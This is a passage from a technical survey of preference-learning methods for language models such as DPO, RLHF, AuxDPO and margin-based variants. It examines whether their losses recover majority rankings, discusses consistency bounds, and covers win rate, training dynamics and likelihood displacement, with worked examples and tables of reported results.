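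Ge and colleagues' proof starts with three responses, a, b and c, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c and everyone else ranks them c, b, a. If the majority is two thirds, the logistic loss gives the first feature a weight of 0.47 and the second a weight of zero. The proof then adds a near-copy of each response. The copy of c loses a little of the first feature and gains even less of the second. Every rater ranks this copy above c, but the trained reward ranks it below c because the second feature has almost no weight. The proof offers the weight vector (1, 1) for the majority order, but that vector doesn't produce it. A vector with enough weight on the second feature does, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) confirms that the error can be corrected.

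*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the construction to four responses and explains why it works. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large reward difference in either direction, which limits the total size of the weights. Most of this limited weight goes to comparisons that are common or involve very different responses, leaving little for a small difference between two similar responses, even if raters agree on it unanimously. The problem does not arise with only three responses whose features don't lie on a line, because two weights can then produce any reward differences.

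The mistake in this type of construction is tiny. If the copy of c is at (−0.01, 0.01) and the other copies are left out, the fitted weights are about 0.33 and 0.21. The copy's reward is then 0.0012 below c's when it should be above, and at $\beta=1$ a log-linear policy makes the copy about 0.1% less probable than c. If the copy is ten times farther away, at (−0.1, 0.1), the unanimous preference affects the fit enough to correct the order. The theorem shows that the correct ranking isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that large errors are common.

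An experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues suggests that the usual loss can misorder responses that the reward model could rank correctly. They used data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 2,000 statements from 500 rankings, with 768 features per statement. A linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss put 17.5% of the majority-preferred pairs in the wrong order, including 2.2% of the unanimous ones. Another linear reward on the same features, fitted by linear programming to match the majority verdicts, got only 1.4% of the pairs wrong, so a linear reward could express almost all of the majority order. The comparison favours linear programming, because that method directly targets the majority verdicts and the test uses the same pairs as the fit. It is still the best evidence here that the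 usual loss can miss an achievable order in practice.

### More flexible policies and better data

A linear reward can produce more orders when it has more features. With one feature, it can produce only two strict orders, and with two features, it can produce at most 30 of the 720 strict orders of six responses. If the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features, and the features are in general position, it can produce every order. In that case it can also match any set of rewards exactly, so a log-linear policy has the same population optimum as a tabular one.

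Flexibility short of that point offers no guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on the weights. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree $k$ uses $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Each of these model classes fails on some dataset, but a larger class may succeed on the same dataset.

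Changing the data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards under idealised conditions, where comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and feature differences are equally large. Even then, the learned ranking can differ from the majority's.

The simplest way to recover the majority order is to replace the labels on each pair with the majority verdict. Ge and colleagues prove that any non-decreasing loss that can fall below its value at a tie then recovers this order whenever the model can express it. If some weights order every pair correctly, multiplying them by a large enough number brings the logistic loss on all the pairs close to zero, whereas a single misordered pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$. This works because the labels are one-sided, which also leaves DPO without a finite optimum. The guarantee doesn't extend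 to IPO, because its loss rises again beyond the target gap.

However, Ge and colleagues prove that no method that uses only majority verdicts and must produce a linear reward can guarantee Pareto optimality, which means always respecting unanimous preferences. They designed a voting rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, checking at each step which responses some choice of reward weights can still place next. The rule assumes that each rater's ranking is linear in the features, and it requires solving up to about $m^2$ linear programs for $m$ responses.

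### Auxiliary variables

In the three-response example, RLHF with the true reward does better than DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen whenever the policy class is too limited and the reward model is not. RLHF learns the exact reward and then finds the best policy in the class, while DPO may find a worse one. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed for the purpose. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO has the advantage. These results compare policies by their value on the RLHF objective, not by how they order the responses. In the example at $\beta=1$, the RLHF optimum is at about $t=-1$, so it also ranks the responses 2, 3, 1.

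AuxDPO tries to reach the RLHF solution without training a reward model. When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays close to the reference model, and the RLHF solution depends on the reward only through the average of $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the reference model's responses. Adding an offset $\delta(y)$ to the reward doesn't change the solution if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

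AuxDPO gives every response in the training data its own offset and learns the offsets together with the policy. The loss for a labelled pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w,y_l)+\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)\big),$$

plus a penalty for violating the condition above. In the large-$\beta$ approximation, the policy's weights and the offsets can together represent any reward, so the true reward is no longer out of reach. After training, developers discard the offsets and keep the policy.

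For the three responses, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset, which cancels when they are compared. An exact fit therefore requires $2\beta t=-1$, or $t=-0.5$ at $\beta=1$. Response 3's offset absorbs the remaining error in its comparisons, so AuxDPO gives the same result for both sets of counts. This result falls short of the exact RLHF optimum, $t=-1$, because $\beta=1$ is too small for the approximation to be accurate.

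The offsets also explain the wrong order. The policy and the offsets together give the right order, 2, 1, 3, but response 3's place in it comes from the offsets, which are not part of the deployed policy. Nasipuri and colleagues found a related problem with their own method, which also adds an adjustable number to each response's linear reward. In one example with four responses, making these adjustments as small as possible gave a linear reward that put four of the six pairs in the wrong order, although another linear reward got only two wrong. They therefore added a penalty, which AuxDPO lacks, for pairs that the linear reward alone puts in the wrong order.

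### AuxDPO on language models

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* tests AuxDPO on three language models. Its main measure is ranking accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. For MMLU-Pro, a pair is ranked correctly if the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the incorrect one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model after training on UltraFeedback.

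| Model | Test set | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +11.3 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six comparisons where the training and test pairs came from the same dataset, though by smaller relative margins. It also did better when the model generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B got 39.3% right with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, up from 25.4% before training.

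These gains are large but may not come from the mechanism in the derivation. The condition on the offsets contains one equation for each trainable weight. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, while the UltraFeedback split has about 340,000 pairs and therefore roughly 680,000 offsets. If the gradients for these responses are linearly independent, only all-zero offsets satisfy every equation, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation checks the condition only approximately, one small batch at a time, and adds a term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. The remaining offsets therefore partly violate the condition.

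The same count suggests that a limited policy class may matter little on the training pairs. A large network has far more weights than there are labelled responses, so it may be able to fit almost any order of those responses, although the probabilities of the $10^{94}$ others would still depend on the same weights. If so, AuxDPO should help most when few weights are trainable. The paper reports a clear advantage when training only the last layer or a small adapter, but the gains in the table come from training all the weights.

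The penalty does seem to matter, however. For Llama 3.2 1B trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, reducing the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.01 lowered the improvement over the starting model from 45.8% to 39.3%, about the same as DPO's 39.6%. Unconstrained offsets can fit the labels on their own, which leaves the policy with less to learn.

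## Whether a lower loss means fewer misordered pairs

The number of pairs in the wrong order matters here, rather than the loss a developer watches fall during DPO training. Gradient descent can't minimise that number directly, because it changes only when a pair flips. A small change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The DPO loss is a smooth substitute, which statisticians call a surrogate loss.

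A surrogate loss is consistent if, as it approaches its lowest possible value, the error of interest also approaches its own. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) calls this Fisher consistency and requires it to hold for every distribution of data. Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether DPO has this property, mostly because "lowest possible" can mean the lowest value any predictor can reach or the lowest a particular network can reach.

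### The guarantee for unrestricted predictors

Wills and colleagues consider a predictor $f$ that takes a prompt and two responses and may return any number. A positive value favors the first response. They measure success by contextual preference accuracy, which for a DPO policy tests the ratio order.

If a share $\eta$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, the logistic loss on that pair is lowest at $f = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. This is positive exactly when $\eta$ is above one half, so a predictor that minimises the loss sides with the majority on every pair and has the highest possible accuracy. The paper credits the result to standard classification theory. It also gives a version for predictors that have not reached the minimum:

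$$P^* - P(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)},$$

where $P$ is the accuracy, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss, and the stars mark the best values that any predictor could achieve.

The excess loss on a pair is again the KL divergence between the true preference probability $\eta$ and the predicted one, $q = \sigma(f)$. By Pinsker's inequality, $|\eta - q|$ is at most the square root of half that divergence. Misordering a pair lowers accuracy by $|2\eta - 1|$, which is at most $2|\eta - q|$ because one half lies between $\eta$ and $q$. Averaging over pairs proves the bound.

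The bound is nearly tight. Raters prefer D to E 73% of the time, and a predictor that only just favors E has an excess loss of 0.111 and an accuracy 0.462 below the best, where the bound allows 0.471. Because the bound depends on the square root of the excess loss, it guarantees accuracy within five percentage points of the best only if the excess loss is below 0.00125. For comparison, training starts from a loss of 0.693. $\mathcal{L}^*$ is also unknown for real data. For D, E and F, compared equally often, it is 0.51, so a policy with that loss has a perfect ratio order.

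According to *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, a convex loss on the gap has this kind of calibration exactly when its slope at zero is negative. DPO and IPO both meet this condition, with slopes at zero of $-\beta/2$ and $-1/\tau$, respectively.

### When the predictor must be a score difference

DPO cannot use an arbitrary $f$. Its prediction is the difference between two implicit rewards, and around any three responses such differences sum to zero. Wills and colleagues measure how far the true log-odds $f^*$ depart from this rule with a quantity they call triangle-curl:

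$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

The quantity $\mathcal{I}$ is zero exactly when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. With sufficiently flexible scores, the lowest excess loss that DPO can reach is at most $\mathcal{I}/24$. If all true and predicted probabilities stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, this lowest excess loss is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$, however large the network.

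Even when DPO's excess loss can't reach zero, the policy can still order every pair correctly. In the earlier case, A beats B and B beats C two thirds of the time each, but A beats C only 60% of the time. With uniform sampling, $\mathcal{I}/24$ is 0.009 and DPO's lowest excess loss is about 0.008. The policy still ranks the responses A, B, C, so its accuracy is as high as any predictor's.

DPO wrongly ranks response 2 first among responses 1, 2 and 3. The loss bound in this case is 0.195, so under the accuracy bound, contextual preference accuracy could drop by as much as 62 percentage points. It actually drops by less than half a point, because DPO misorders only the top two responses, and raters split 51 to 49 on that pair.

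### A guarantee that fails on one pair

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask for a guarantee relative to a limited class of scorers, such as the reward functions that one network architecture can express. They want a function $\Gamma$, with $\Gamma(0)=0$, such that for any data and any scorer in the class,

$$\text{error} - \text{best error in the class} \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\text{loss} - \text{best loss in the class}\big).$$

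This is called an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound, after the usual symbol for the class. (The full version has correction terms, which vanish in the case below.) The paper proves that no useful bound of this kind exists if the class meets three conditions. First, the class contains the scorer that gives everything a score of zero. Second, for any given pair, some scorer in the class orders it correctly. Third, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a pair that no scorer in the class separates by as much as $\varepsilon$. The paper calls the third condition equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the usual definition.

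The proof needs only one pair. With $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a pair that every scorer separates by less than 0.01, and suppose that the data consist of this pair alone, with every rater preferring the second response.
2. Some scorer orders the pair correctly, so the best error in the class is 0.
3. The all-zero scorer leaves the pair tied. The paper's convention resolves ties in favour of the first response, so its error is 1.
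4. The all-zero scorer has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.6931$. No scorer in the class can get below $\log(1+e^{-0.01}) = 0.6882$.
5. An excess loss of at most 0.005 therefore accompanies an error of 100%, so $\Gamma(0.005)$ must be at least 1.

As $\varepsilon$ decreases, the excess loss approaches zero but the error stays at 1. If $\Gamma$ is continuous at zero, it must therefore be at least 1 everywhere, so the bound only limits the error to at most 100%.

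The argument also holds without the tie convention, because the class must contain a scorer that gets some such pair strictly wrong. That scorer's excess loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ at $\beta=1$, which still goes to zero. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) had already reached the same conclusion for linear scorers and small neural networks with bounded weights. Bounded weights limit how much the score can change between two similar inputs.

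### Why the two results are compatible

The papers measure excess loss from different baselines. Wills and colleagues use the lowest loss that an unrestricted predictor could reach, which is zero in the one-pair example, so the all-zero scorer has an excess of 0.693 and their bound correctly gives no guarantee. Mohri and Zhong use the lowest loss within the class, which is 0.688 because the class cannot separate the pair, so the excess is 0.005. A policy that has nearly reached the best loss its network allows may therefore still be far from the best loss overall.

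The abstract of *Mind the Gap* goes further and says that minimising the surrogate to zero "can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". This is true of the excess loss within the class but not of the loss itself. A labelled pair whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order has a DPO loss of at least $\log 2$, so if the average loss on a set of labels is 0.10, at most 14% of them can be misordered. (For the probability order, the threshold on each pair also depends on the reference log-ratio.)

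It is also doubtful that language models meet the theorem's conditions. Mohri and Zhong argue that they do, because a continuous model gives near-synonyms similar scores. But they later assume that a model can multiply its logits by any factor. Scaling can then make any slight separation of a pair arbitrarily wide, so the equicontinuity condition fails. The paper itself proves that minimising the DPO loss is consistent for such models when the data are finite and the labels don't conflict. Capping the length of prompts and responses also breaks the condition, because it leaves finitely many pairs, one of which has the smallest achievable separation. Fine-tuning with a small adapter or for few steps does limit the separations that a model reaches, and the theorem seems more useful as a warning about such fine-tuning than as a fact about neural networks in general.

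The hard pair is also chosen to suit the class. In a real dataset, how much such pairs matter depends on how often they occur. Mao and colleagues tested a scorer that may abstain, for a penalty, on inputs that are too close together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, their reported losses imply that only about one pair in a thousand was closer than 0.5, and abstaining on those pairs made almost no difference. Text may be different, but raters will usually be indifferent between two responses that mean the same thing, so ordering them wrongly does little harm. A small edit with a large effect, such as a wrong digit in a drug dose, is more troubling.

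Finally, the theorem concerns the order of scores, and in DPO the score is the implicit reward. Even a repaired guarantee would therefore cover the order of the policy-to-reference probability ratios, not the order of the probabilities the policy uses to sample responses for users.

### Adding a margin

The repair that Mohri and Zhong propose is to demand a margin $\gamma$ between the two scores. If every scorer in the class separated every pair by at least $\gamma$, measured in units of implicit reward, the excess error would be at most the excess loss divided by $\gamma$. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a continuous scorer whose preference changes from one prompt to another must pass through a tie. Instead they shift the loss, which then has the same form as CPO with a constant margin:

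$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y_w,y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

The bound for the shifted loss has an extra term that accounts for the class's inability to meet the margin. For the hard pair above, with $\gamma = 1$, that term is 0.994, so the bound still permits an error of 99% on the pair that motivated it. The bound is informative only for classes that can separate the pairs, and the counterexample does not arise for those classes. The paper's claim that a margin is necessary for consistency is therefore too strong.

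A margin can still be useful because it keeps a pair's gradient weight higher for longer after the pair flips, when the weight would shrink under plain DPO. Like CPO's margin, it can also correct the probability order. With $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that meets the margin on a pair orders the pair correctly if the reference log-ratio is below 7.

Adding a margin to the DPO loss exaggerates the strength of preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one response and the labels occur in that proportion. DPO's optimal difference in implicit reward is 0.41, which corresponds to 60%. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.73, or 68%, and a margin of 3 raises it to 2.3, or 91%. The order stays correct in this calculation. But when two nearly synonymous responses have only a single label, the winner is close to random, and a large margin pushes the policy harder toward it.

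Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) therefore makes the margin proportional to the distance between the two responses. This distance can be measured by text embeddings, by the number of edits that turn one response into the other, or by the gap between a reward model's scores. With embeddings or edits, two near-synonyms get almost no margin, which avoids most of the exaggeration. But two responses that differ only by a wrong digit in a drug dose also get almost no margin, even though the theory requires one for such pairs. Only the reward gap could distinguish these cases.

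### Tests of SA-DPO

Mohri and Zhong first trained Llama-3-8B on 100 pairs of near-identical responses. DPO finished with a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO with a loss of 0.003. They conclude that DPO stalled because it has to enforce a margin on synonyms, but standard DPO has no margin. In their results, SA-DPO separated the synonyms more, with an average gap of 6.32 against DPO's 1.70. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these gaps correspond to preference probabilities of 99.8% and 85%, for responses that were meant to be interchangeable. SA-DPO's margin doesn't explain the difference well either. Its loss and gap imply a margin of about 0.5, which for a tabular policy given the same gradient steps would raise a gap of 1.70 only to about 2.05. Something else probably differed between the runs.

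The second test concerns how steeply a loss penalizes misordered pairs. If a model can separate scores by at most $K$, and $\Phi$ is the loss as a function of the score difference, the shifted bound cannot rule out an error of $\Phi(K-\gamma)/\Phi(-\gamma)$. With $K=1$ and $\gamma=2$, this is 0.62 for the logistic loss, 0.44 for a squared hinge and 0.30 for a cubed hinge, so the steeper losses have better guarantees. The theorem assumes a loss that never increases with the score difference, which strictly excludes IPO's. On Anthropic's dialogues, with a small adapter and a margin of 1, the final accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubed hinge. Raters disagree too often for any model to predict 99.7% of new labels, so these figures almost certainly measure how well each model fitted its training pairs, including the mislabelled ones.

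The results on UltraFeedback are more informative. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on 20,000 pairs. The test pairs were split at the median distance between responses, and the hard pairs are the 20% whose responses were most alike. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
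| Hard | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The eleven-point gain over DPO on the hard pairs is far larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 1.5 points, but it is hard to attribute to the theory. SA-DPO's margin is smallest on pairs like these, so its loss there is nearly the same as DPO's, and the gain would have to come indirectly from training on the other pairs. The comparison with SimPO doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive margin, because SimPO also drops the reference model and averages over tokens. The natural control would be DPO with a fixed margin of the same average size, which the paper doesn't report.

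With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on another dataset, SA-DPO beat DPO by about two points on both distinct and similar pairs. An automatic judge preferred its responses to DPO's on 58.5% of 200 prompts. A margin probably helps somewhat, but these experiments don't establish that it should be smaller for more similar pairs.

### Win rate as the goal

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, object to treating misordered pairs as the error to reduce, as the discussion above does. They prove that an evaluation of a generative model can account for both the preferences in the data and how often responses occur only if it is a form of win rate. Counting misordered pairs accounts for the preferences but ignores how often the model would produce either response.

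A policy's win rate is the chance that one of its responses beats an opponent's:

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\nu}\big[p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the opponent's distribution. When the opponent is the comparison pool, this is the first term of the IPO objective. The DPO loss averages over labelled pairs instead of the policy's own responses, and it depends only on ratios to the reference probabilities. Tripling the probability of a very rare response can lower the loss a lot while hardly affecting what users see.

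A policy with a lower DPO loss can therefore have a lower win rate. In an invented example, A, B and C keep their Bradley–Terry rewards of $\log 4$, $\log 2$ and 0, but the reference model now gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. All three pairs are equally common, $\beta$ is 1, and win rates are measured against the reference model. S and T are two policies that training might produce.

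| | Reference | S | T | DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.06, 0.34, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.59, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.63, 0.32 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.817 | 0.591 |
| Pairs in the right ratio order | all tied | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pairs in the right probability order | 0 of 3 (one tie) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Win rate | 50.0% | 48.8% | 51.3% | 53.4% |
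| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.072 |

S has a much lower loss than T and a better ratio order, yet it wins less often, even against the reference model. S triples the probability of A, which improves two of the three comparisons, but A remains rare. It also moves a lot of probability from B to C, the worst response. T gives A too little probability and so gets two comparisons wrong, but it correctly favours B over C, the two responses that users actually receive. The pull toward the reference model can't justify preferring S, because T is closer to it. IPO's loss at $\tau = 0.25$ is also lower for S.

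The optimum, however, has the highest win rate in the table. When preferences fit Bradley–Terry and the policy is tabular, the DPO optimum wins at least half the time against the reference model, because it multiplies each reference probability by a factor that increases with the reward. In this example, a tabular policy trained with small gradient steps would not pass through S, and its win rate would rise throughout training. A network might end up near S if A and C shared wording, so that raising the probability of one also raised the probability of the other.

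The win rate can also keep rising after the loss has passed its minimum. A policy that always answered A would give up all variety and reach a higher win rate, 72.9%, but its DPO loss would be infinite, because the loss rewards matching the strength of each preference and this policy overstates all of A's advantages.

He, Guo and colleagues (*Ultra-DPO*, 2026) observed a similar split in a real DPO run, where accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising after the win rate peaked.

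## How the order changes during training

The population optima in the earlier sections assume perfect training on perfect data. In practice, training usually stops when the loss on held-out pairs stops improving, and at that point the trained model still misorders most of the pairs that the reference model misordered.

### Measured ranking accuracy

Chen and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2024, testing more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets. The preference-tuned models, which included Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on nearly all the datasets. The clear exception was a synthetic dataset on which most 7B models scored 75–80%, but models without preference training did equally well.

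Two of the models, Tulu 2 7B and Zephyr 7B, are available both before and after DPO. On all six datasets, DPO changed their ranking accuracy by less than one percentage point. On Anthropic's test dialogues, Tulu 2 went from 46.7% to 46.1% and Zephyr from 46.2% to 46.5%.

The later measurements are mixed. Ordinary DPO usually raised ranking accuracy in the 2025 AuxDPO experiments, but it barely improved Qwen2.5-7B's ordering of ranked lists in the 2026 tests by Haldar and colleagues.

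### How much the optimum explains

Chen and colleagues compared the measured scores with the idealised ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the optimal policy would order correctly according to the pairwise formula. They used pairs from AlpacaFarm because four people had labelled each one, and tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. The idealised columns give the lowest, median and highest results.

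| Model | Actual | Idealised | Actual, per token | Idealised, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

Chen and colleagues call the difference between actual and idealised accuracy the alignment gap. At face value, the optimum explains very little of the poor performance. Zephyr is 58 points short of a perfect score, and the optimum accounts for only one of those points at the median $\beta$ and ten at the least favourable $\beta$.

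However, the figures for whole responses are hard to reconcile with the formula. Idealised accuracy can only fall as $\beta$ rises, so the median is the result for $\beta = 1$. At that value, the optimum corrects a wrongly ordered pair only if the reference log-ratio is at most 1.1 for a three-to-one vote, or 6.9 for a unanimous one (Chen and colleagues replaced 100% with 99.9%). Suppose that 58% of the pairs start in the wrong order and the log-ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, less than half the spread measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The formula then gives an idealised accuracy of about 44% for three-to-one votes and 56% for unanimous ones, both far below 99%. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 64% and almost 100%, so the optimum would explain more than half of the shortfall when preferences are split but almost none of it when they are unanimous.

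The per-token figures are more plausible because log-ratios per token are usually small, but DPO does not train towards a per-token optimum. Neither comparison isolates the effect of stopping early, because the idealised policy has learned from all four votes on these exact pairs, while the real models probably trained on other data.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence because it tests the model on its own training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues for five epochs and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the gap between the two responses widened in pairs that were already in the right order. When the validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order. Since slightly more than half the pairs started in the wrong order, these corrections add at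 most about five percentage points to ranking accuracy, before subtracting the pairs that went from right to wrong.

Each of these pairs has only one label, so DPO has no finite optimum on them. With enough training, a sufficiently flexible policy would put nearly every training pair in the labelled order. This failure is therefore mostly due to stopping training early, and almost none of it is due to the optimum. Ranking accuracy improved substantially later in the run, but only after the model had begun to overfit.

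### Why the gradient fades

In the DPO gradient, a labelled pair has the weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ (before multiplying by $\beta$), where $h = s + c$ is the log-ratio gap between winner and loser. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. The reference probabilities are constants, so a step on the pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the gap then grows in proportion to

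$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2,$$

which is never negative. The larger gap gives the pair a smaller weight, so the next step does less.

The weight depends on $h$ and not on $s$, so two pairs with the same $h$ have the same weight even if the policy ranks one correctly and the other incorrectly.

For an isolated pair and a tabular policy, $\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$ is always 2, so the time needed to reach a tie has an exact formula. With small steps, it is proportional to

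$$\frac{e^{\beta c} + \beta c - 1}{\beta^2}.$$

The table compares this time with the time the pair would need if its weight stayed at one half.

| Reference log-ratio $c$, at $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight at the tie | Slowdown from fading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.1 times |
| 50 | 0.007 | 15 times |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 1,100 times |

The fading weight is therefore the main obstacle only when the reference error is large. Smaller errors go uncorrected because training ends too soon. For example, when the loss on a pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.6, the weight is still 0.45, but the gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is only about 2, which is too small to correct a pair with $c = 5$.

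Lowering $\beta$ makes the optimum more likely to have the right order, but it can slow training. By the formula, plain gradient descent corrects a pair fastest at $\beta = 2/c$, which is 0.1 for $c = 20$, and takes five times as long at $\beta = 0.01$ because every step is smaller. Chen and colleagues used the RMSProp optimiser, which rescales gradients and so removes much of this effect.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

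Chen and colleagues also used 500 training prompts to measure the trained Pythia model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its responses to the reference model's. Early in training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

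They then varied $k$, the factor that multiplies $c$ in the DPO loss, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. This changes the weights on the pairs from the first training step. For a pair with $c = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the starting weight is 0.88 at $k = 0$, 0.50 at $k = 1$ and 0.12 at $k = 2$. A small $k$ thus puts more weight on misordered pairs, while a $k$ above 1 puts less weight on them, as if their order were already partly corrected. Win rate and ranking accuracy moved in the same direction when $k$ was at least 1.25, but not reliably at smaller values.

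They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. The experiment used only one 2.8-billion-parameter model and one dataset, and it did not test this explanation directly. But ranking accuracy can improve while the win rate gets worse if probability moves from both listed responses to something else.

### When both responses lose probability

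Preference training can lower the probability of preferred responses, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper attributes this to how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the preceding text into a vector called the hidden embedding, and each token's score is the inner product of that vector and the token's own output vector. When the preferred and dispreferred responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose output vector points in that direction.

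In an invented example, the output vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 2) for "Yes". The first coordinate measures how affirmative the word is. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, 0), towards more affirmative answers. The table shows the effect with $\beta = 1$ if only the hidden embedding changes.

| Distance moved | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss |
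|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Once the embedding has moved by 1, the pair is in the right order, so ranking accuracy on it has gone from 0% to 100%. But both answers in the pair are less probable than at the start, although the preferred answer's probability rose slightly before it fell. The most probable answer is now "Yes", which was not in the pair.

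In a real network, training also changes the output vectors, which pushes up the preferred token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that with one training pair of single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, this probability cannot fall. With such a pair, displacement therefore comes from changes to the hidden embedding, which all the tokens share.

### The single-token experiments

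Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether the model would make a given statement. After one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of one-word answers. The table gives the preferred token's probability before and after its largest fall, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | DPO | IPO |
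|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.91 to 0.66 |

The falls under DPO range from 0.21 to 0.96. Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. These runs show that it can also happen with one prompt and one-word answers.

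The falls are measured between any two training steps, not from the start of training to the end. In four of the six DPO rows, the preferred token was still more probable after 100 steps than before DPO, by 0.18 to 0.86 on average. These runs show that continued training can undo an earlier gain, but not that DPO made the preferred answer less probable overall.

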